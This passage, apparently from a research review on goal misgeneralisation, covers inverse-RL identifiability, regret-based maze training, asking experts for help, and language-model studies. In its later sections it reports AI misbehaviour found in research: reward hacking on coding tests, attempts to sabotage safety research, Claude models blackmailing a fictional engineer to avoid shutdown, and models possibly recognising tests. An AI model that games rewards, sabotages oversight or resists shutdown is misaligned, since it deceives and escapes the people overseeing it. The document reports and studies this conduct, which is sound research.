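Amin and Singh (2016) generalize this distinction in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call an ambiguity representational if it concerns only how one writes the reward, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each. An ambiguity is experimental if the environments observed so far do not distinguish between two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate experimental ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of environments, unless the agent is indifferent between all states.

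Few choices are needed because each one can halve the range in which a state's value might lie. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and the agent must choose between staying in some state for ever and a lottery that gives the best state with probability p and the worst otherwise. If it takes the lottery at p = 0.5, that state is worth no more than 0.5, and the next offer can be p = 0.25. Ten such choices determine the state's value to within about 0.001.

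Amin and Singh's agents act forever, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which behavior is best. The constant can change the best behavior if the agent can end the episode by reaching the coin, because a positive reward at every step would encourage the agent to avoid the coin.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that picks better actions more often but not always, so its choices also show how much better one action is than another. Let π(a|s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

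f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

leads to exactly this behaviour, where λ controls how random the agent is and E is the average over possible next states. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 values of v free.

Observing the same agent in a second environment gives a second expression for the same 40 rewards. The two expressions must be equal, which gives 40 equations for only 20 unknown values of v. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors γ, determine the reward up to a constant.

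No environment can reveal shaping if the reward may depend on the next state. But f depends only on the current state and action, so shaping must be averaged over the possible next states, and the same potential gives a different f when the transition probabilities differ. A second environment can therefore usually rule shaping out. However, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the reward remains ambiguous if one non-trivial change to it amounts to shaping in both environments, which can happen even when they look quite different.

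### From an observer's conclusion to a trained agent

These theorems are about what an observer can infer from an agent that already has a reward function. A developer has the opposite problem, knowing the reward but not what the trained network will do outside its training environments. Even if a set of environments would reveal the reward to an observer, training in them need not produce an agent that pursues it, for several reasons.

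Suppose the floor is grey in environment A and white in B. An agent that goes right on grey floors and left on white ones acts optimally in both while ignoring the coin. An observer who considers only rewards for coins and positions would infer that the agent wants the coin. But on a grey floor with the coin on the left, the agent would go right. The theorems avoid this problem because their environments all have the same states and differ only in how actions lead from one state to another. In deployment, however, an agent often encounters states that never occurred in training.

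The theorems also assume that the agent acts on one fixed reward wherever it is. Brown and Young's results give this some support. For each agent, they fitted a score to each object, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Evidence against this assumption comes from the CoinRun agents, whose actors and critics pointed to different goals, and from the mixtures that Dorn and colleagues report.

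Finally, Amin and Singh's observer sees optimal behaviour, whereas training can leave an agent slightly suboptimal. If an agent goes left in even one level where the coin is on the left, the observer can rule out the right end as its goal. But if such levels are rare, training may never correct an agent that always goes right, just as it may not correct a classifier when the cases that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one are rare.

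Langosco and colleagues therefore call the link between the two problems only an analogy. To correct a proxy goal, a developer needs environments where pursuing it earns noticeably less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Some training methods search for these environments by looking for high regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return.

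## Whether training can find the situations that expose a wrong goal

If a program can find the environments where a proxy goal leads to high regret, training there should correct the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works under ideal conditions and shows that existing programs partly achieve it in small mazes.

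### Distinguishing levels

A level is one specific environment, such as a maze with its walls, starting point and cheese in fixed places. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the policy's average return under the intended goal and V* is the highest average return that any policy can achieve in that level.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

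A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret above a chosen constant C under the true goal. Suppose the true goal is to get the cheese, the proxy goal is to reach the corner of the maze, and the cheese is not in the corner. An agent could go to the corner and stay there, or go to the corner and then look for the cheese. Both policies are optimal for the proxy goal, but the first never gets the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

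The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Suppose ordinary training can produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has average regret above βC there.

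The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level but does badly by the intended goal in every distinguishing level. By definition, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

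For example, suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.05, and the policy has a regret of 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average regret in training is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is below ε, so it counts as near-optimal. The table keeps ε at 0.05 and varies α.

| Share α of distinguishing levels | Average regret of a policy that fails in all of them | Largest share of them in which a near-optimal policy can fail |
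|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 10% |

The last column is ε/α, capped at 1. This ratio also limits a predictor's deployment error when distinguishing cases are rare. Raising α above ε therefore gradually reduces the possible failures.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case expected regret, or minimax regret. For each policy, an adversary (a program that chooses levels) picks the distribution Λ of levels with the highest average regret. Training then looks for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible:

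min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels. The policy's average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, twenty times the tolerance, no matter how small α was.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see which level it is in, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible value has an average regret of at most ε in deployment. Such an agent could act optimally in every level with a single policy, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so developers don't need to know what it is.

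The same ε is a much stricter standard for worst-case regret than for average regret. A policy with an average regret of 0.05 can fail completely in one level out of 20, while one with a worst-case regret of 0.05 can't exceed that regret in any level. The theorem describes policies that meet the worst-case standard but doesn't show that training can find one.

The guarantee also depends on the adversary. If the adversary's levels always come within η of the highest possible regret, the bound becomes ε + η. If the adversary never finds a distinguishing level, η could be as large as 1. With ε = 0.05, the bound would then be 1.05, which guarantees nothing because regret here ranges from 0 to 1.

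The guarantee weakens further if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two closed doors, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5 on these levels. An agent could then have a regret of 0.5 on levels where the cheese is visible and still count as optimal, because improving there would not lower its worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 refinement by Beukman and colleagues that could address this.

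### Three mazes

To compare the two approaches, the researchers built three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. For each kind, they wrote one generator that produced mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that produced mostly distinguishing ones, then mixed the two with α between 0.001% and 10%. They also trained agents with α = 0 and α = 100% for comparison.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Mostly distinguishing levels |
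|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

Domain randomisation trains on levels drawn directly from the mixture. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws from the same mixture but estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in a buffer. The version in this study updates the agent only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also adds altered copies of the levels it has trained on, for instance with a wall moved. In the main experiments, its edits could produce more distinguishing levels from an existing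 one, but not from an ordinary level.

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, domain randomisation failed when fewer than about 10% of training levels were distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, it failed below about 1%. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, but competently pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to greatly reduce the problem in CoinRun.

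The failures occurred even when training included many levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on batches of 256 levels, or about 1.6 million levels in total. With α = 1%, about 16,000 of these came from the generator that places the cheese at random, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

PLR and ACCEL both learned the intended goal in this maze at α = 1%, and some versions did so at lower values. Both methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than these levels occurred in the mixture. ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers computed with a path-finding algorithm, gave the best results. This version was robust in all three mazes at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

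The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to run as domain randomisation because they also have to try out levels for the buffer, but extra training did not close the gap for domain randomisation. In Cheese on a Dish, training it beyond 200 million steps gradually corrected the goal at α = 0.1%, which is consistent with the theorem if longer training lowers ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

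In a harder test, the researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly for every region size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one, which made the proxy goal easier to learn. When the dish also had only one channel, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low values of α. The theorem about average return shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can count as near-optimal. Whether training produces that policy also depends on the learner's inductive bias and, as Brown and Young found, on earlier training.

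### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level, which is rarely feasible outside simple mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested a more realistic estimate, which subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there.

This estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. According to the researchers, this happened because an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate misses much of its regret there.

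Suppose that each chest is worth 1, without discounting, and that an agent spends most of its time collecting keys. In a distinguishing level with three chests, it has never opened more than one and now opens one on average, so its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. In an ordinary level, it once opened three chests and now opens two on average, so its estimated regret is 3 − 2 = 1. The adversary will keep the ordinary level and discard the distinguishing level, which could have corrected the agent. ACCEL then worsens this by filling the buffer with edited copies of ordinary levels.

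Misestimated regret is a problem for all of these methods. *TRACED* (2025) notes that they rely on stand-ins for regret because the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), misestimation can make the generator overemphasise tasks where an agent did badly by chance, or overlook informative ones.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a better estimate of regret for mazes in which only a few levels require a key to open a door. They use the agent's value network, which predicts the return from each state. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.2 at the start, and the agent later reaches a state with a predicted return of 0.8 but then wanders off. Ignoring discounting, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the regret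 is at least 0.6 if the predictions are correct and the environment is deterministic. They also generate each maze while the agent explores it, which makes it easier to tell which parts of the maze raised the regret. They report better performance than existing methods, especially in large mazes.

They aim to improve general performance on unfamiliar levels, though, and their estimate may be less useful for detecting a wrong goal. If a value network has learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin, as the critics in CoinRun apparently had, the estimate will not count passing the coin as a missed opportunity. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid training on impossible levels. An agent that always ran past the coin would never solve the distinguishing levels, so the program would discard them.

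Training on the levels with the lowest return would avoid estimating the best possible return, but it fails because it favors impossible levels. These have the lowest possible return but zero regret, since no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the buffer's levels for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels.

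### Generating the levels and rewarding them correctly

PLR can't replay a level that never occurs, so it can't help when α = 0. ACCEL can help if its edits can create distinguishing levels. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the final edit move the cheese to a random position or swap the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralisation even at α = 0.

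This shows that the original training distribution doesn't have to contain levels that expose the wrong goal. But the researchers wrote an edit that varied exactly the feature on which the two goals differed. A developer who knew to do that could have placed the cheese at random from the start, and domain randomisation would have worked too. Using regret to guide the search is more useful when a generator can vary thousands of features and nobody knows which matter, because the search can concentrate on the few that expose a wrong goal. If the generator can't vary the relevant feature, no search over its levels will expose the wrong goal.

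Regret-maximising training also needs the reward to be correct in the levels it finds. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 when a camera detects that it has reached the cheese. In 0.1% of levels, the camera mistakes a yellow sticker for a large piece of cheese and gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Under domain randomisation, an agent that ignores the sticker loses only 0.0005 on average, so it can pass as near-optimal. A regret-maximising adversary would instead keep choosing levels with stickers until the agent learned to go to the stickers. The adversary finds rare errors in the reward the same way it finds rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, and so trains the agent to exploit those errors.

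Wider training therefore depends on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. In the meantime, people could inspect the levels with the highest regret before the agent trains on them, but this would be practical only for a small sample.

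They also expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. It is plausible that the search for levels would improve, but a more capable adversary would also be better at finding errors in the reward.

Experiments in small mazes may reveal little about advanced systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This is a good reason not to infer catastrophic behaviour from the maze results. But a system that can explain the intended goal may not act on it, so this ability doesn't show which goal training would produce in a larger system.

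### Asking an expert

If developers can't generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin placed at random. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the expert to choose its next action.

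In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. It always did better with help than without, even when it asked rarely. However, it mostly asked after it had already passed the coin, when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when the coin first came into view.

Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training, to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. This worked better than relying on the agent's uncertainty about its actions, especially when the detector examined the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests bring in the expert earlier in the level, before the agent has made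 a mistake.

To find out how much better the timing could be, researchers trained controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. These did far better than any of the other methods, but developers would not normally have access to the test levels. A controller that received the raw image called in the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A controller that received only the agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

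Trinh and colleagues think this suggests that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, which would explain why the agent did not ask when the coin appeared. The evidence is indirect, since the controller may have relied on ledges only because they were an easier cue. Langosco and colleagues' agents also did not completely ignore a visible coin, so they may have retained some information about it.

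A larger comparison confirms that choosing when to ask is difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Controllers trained on the test tasks did substantially better in ten of the 19. Many of the changes between training and testing, such as larger mazes or harder levels, seem to test capability more than goals, so the results are only partly about goal misgeneralisation.

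Danesh and colleagues also had to choose, without seeing the test tasks, how often the agent should ask for help. They simulated deployment by training a deliberately weaker agent and letting the original agent act as its expert on the training tasks. Methods that used this simulation achieved the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. The researchers excluded several other environments where they could not make the weaker agent perform about as well as the original agent did in deployment.

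Methods that let an agent ask for help can also have mathematical guarantees. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can make irreversible mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do in its current state. They define regret as the agent's shortfall from the mentor's total reward, rather than from the best possible return. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, they give an algorithm for which both the average regret per step and the frequency of requests approach zero over time.

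The average regret per step can approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the total regret over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving constants aside, the average after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 but still about 0.53 for n = 10. If each state is an image described by its pixels, n is in the many thousands and the average shrinks far more slowly.

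The guarantee also assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The agent uses this similarity to decide when a situation is unfamiliar. Two CoinRun images that differ only in the coin's position have almost identical pixels, yet they may require different actions. If the agent's measure of similarity ignores the coin, the agent will treat the new position as familiar and run past the coin without asking.

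## What language models trained on broad data show

The text that language models learn from varies in more ways than anyone could list, while a maze generator varies a few features that a programmer chose. If broad data alone could determine which predictor a pipeline returns, we should see this in language models.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that get a high reward more likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences. For mathematics and coding, it may instead come from a program that checks the result, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

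Most of the breadth in a language model's training data comes from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that this stage typically uses most of the data and computing power, and that later training may not easily overwrite the tendencies a model acquires there. The later stages use narrower data, which can be ambiguous in the same way as a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass.

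### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had already undergone safety training, on code with security flaws. The model could have fit these examples by changing only how it wrote code or by becoming harmful on any subject. More coding problems could not have shown which change had occurred, but questions unrelated to code did. Some of the model's answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

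The general change was far from complete. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, with two seeds each. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how far the models fine-tuned on insecure code scored below those fine-tuned on secure code.

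| Model | Parameters | Gap, one seed | Gap, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no such effect, so the data does not inevitably produce the general change. It's less clear how much depends on the seed, because a gap can be significant for one seed and not the other even when the underlying effect is the same, and two runs are very few compared with the hundred copies of BERT.

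*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect also weakens with distance from the training data. The researchers compared the model's internal representation of each test prompt before fine-tuning with its average representation of the training prompts. The further apart these were, the less likely the fine-tuned model was to give a misaligned answer. The correlation was strong in all twelve settings they tested. These models therefore seem to learn something between the narrow change and the fully general one.

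### Why the general change is easier to learn

Models fine-tuned on insecure code often answer ordinary questions incoherently, so Turner, Soligo and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on bad advice in a single area, such as finance. They also trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalising changes to its answers in other areas, and compared it with the generally misaligned model produced by ordinary fine-tuning. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower training loss for a weight change of the same size, and more stable, with its loss rising less when the weights were disturbed.

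The earlier example with unequal features shows how training can rely mostly on the feature that needs the smaller weight. Suppose every training prompt activates a feature for "advice" with size 3 and a feature for "money" with size 1, and training has to shift the output by 1. "Advice" alone would need a weight of 1/3, while "money" alone would need a weight of 1. Gradient descent from zero gives "advice" a weight of 0.3 and "money" a weight of 0.1. A medical question activates only "advice", so its output shifts by 0.9, nearly as much as for a finance question.

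Pretraining probably supplies the large general feature. Web text contains many harmful characters, and Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions inside a language model that correspond to such characters. Strengthening these directions increased misbehaviour on a wide range of tasks. If this is right, broad pretraining left the fine-tuning data ambiguous but made one of the two solutions much easier to reach.

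In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate schedule to look for a narrower solution, one that fits the training data with less effect on behaviour elsewhere. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods may still find narrower solutions.

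Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic because their models learned the task before they became misaligned. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code, and its answers to other questions were still no worse than the comparison model's. The average across the seven runs that showed the effect was also 93%, although one run had reached only 75%.

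These findings are compatible, since the training loss can keep falling after a model has learned most of a skill. But Schreiber and Goldstein could tell when to stop training only by testing the models on prompts unrelated to code. A developer who monitored only the coding task would have had no reason to stop at step 8.

### Safety training that covered only chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic problem than deliberately training a model to write insecure code, which no ordinary developer would do. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about reward hacks, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that allowed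 these hacks.

The model learned to exploit flaws in its training environments. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways, and even tried to sabotage safety research. The reward was faulty because it reinforced hacks, but the environments did not train the model to commit sabotage, so the sabotage attempts depended on how the model generalised.

MacDiarmid's team then applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over many steps. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked. This fits the case for breadth, because a model that behaves well only in chats looks the same in chat-only training as one that behaves well everywhere. Another remedy was to let the model keep using the hacks but tell it during training that they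 were acceptable, which largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading.

Anthropic found a similar gap in models it had released. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They think this is largely why the models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

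The obvious remedy was to add training examples similar to the tests. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after different kinds of added training.

| Added training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
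| Similar scenarios, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action, in situations close to the one tested, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. A transcript in which the assistant ignores an opportunity for blackmail without giving a reason fits many rules, including one that applies only to that kind of story. A transcript that includes the reason probably fits fewer.

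In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant took no action, so this data differed most from the tests. But it worked as well as a set 28 times its size, and did better on a broader assessment. Here too, the answers themselves mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

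Training on scenarios similar to the tests made the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly by adding tools and more complex instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning environments. The tools were useless for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, but performance on the three scenarios improved faster. The effect was small but significant, so even superficial variety seems to help.

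Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models, and outside researchers can't repeat the full training. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss.

### Identical examples after different earlier training

If earlier training affects what a model learns from ambiguous examples, two models with different earlier training should learn different things from the same examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention cost.

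The researchers used midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on documents about AIs that follow the charter, and another on documents about AIs that maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in all of which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. Finally, they tested both copies on voyages where the two choices differed.

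| Midtraining | Choice in line with it, ambiguous examples only | The same, with 2% of examples favouring the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Models fine-tuned on the same data made opposite choices because they had earlier been trained on different documents. This is direct evidence that the earlier training, not the fine-tuning examples, determined which rule the models learned.

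Replacing 164 of the examples then undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining. Baines and colleagues warn that a few mistakes in fine-tuning data can override a carefully instilled motive. The result also supports the case for varied data, because distinguishing cases were effective even though they made up only 2% of the total, as in CoinRun. But these cases can push a model in either direction, so a developer has to make sure they are correct.

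When trained only on ambiguous examples, the model midtrained on the charter kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew's price rose. With 2% conflicting examples added, it chose that crew less often as the price rose, so those few examples had not simply replaced one motive with the other. The model behaved much like an agent with mixed goals that stops going for the coin when the detour is too long.

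One model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and another did so 13% of the time, but in conversation both endorsed the charter about equally often. Asking the models about their motives would therefore not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that appeared in its midtraining documents but were not demonstrated in fine-tuning. The documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated five. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions.

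With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples, most of the effect of midtraining disappeared in models that answered without reasoning first. A model that reasoned first often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

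Most of these results come from one seed per condition, and the world is invented, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two histories, though, because the pattern recurred at other model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

### Does alignment training carry over to new settings?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to influence behaviour through documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

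On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. But in most chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In agentic tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitutional documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions and answers. The documents Kutasov and colleagues used also described the character the model was supposed to adopt. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted in their experiments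 but faded in OpenAI's.

Training data that contain only good behaviour may not show where that behaviour should stop. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in one context, then tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Checking every training example for mistakes would not have prevented this, because the answers were appropriate in their original context.

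Attempts to limit where a model misbehaves can fail. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses midtraining to tie misbehaviour to an invented word, so that it won't appear without that word. This worked in some experiments, but in one environment the misbehaviour became tied to the format of the training instructions instead. A test without that format would have missed it.

Adding more kinds of safety data doesn't reliably help either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that doing so helped models that monitor other AIs detect some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, but had little or even a negative effect on how well they detected other failures.

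The most favourable evidence comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The table compares the resulting models with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing power.

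| Subject of the added conversations | Tests | Better | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve areas, including law, health and education | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

Training on health conversations alone raised the model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems from 0.14 to 0.40. This is the beneficial counterpart of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data changes behaviour broadly. The result suggests that training on one subject can improve behaviour in many others, provided a general solution is easier for the model to learn than a narrow one.

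The conversations alone were not enough to improve the model. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial behaviour itself, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

Some of the improvement reflects greater caution, since the refusal rate in the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But on questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests. A larger uncertainty is how much the scores would change if OpenAI retrained both models with new seeds. The error bars cover only variation between test samples, and Sanchez and colleagues want researchers to include variation between seeds.

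It's also unclear why the model behaves better. A model that has become more honest and one that has learned to recognise tests could both score well. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests based on real users' conversations, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. The smaller gain might mean that the model recognises some of the artificial tests, or just that real conversations offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.
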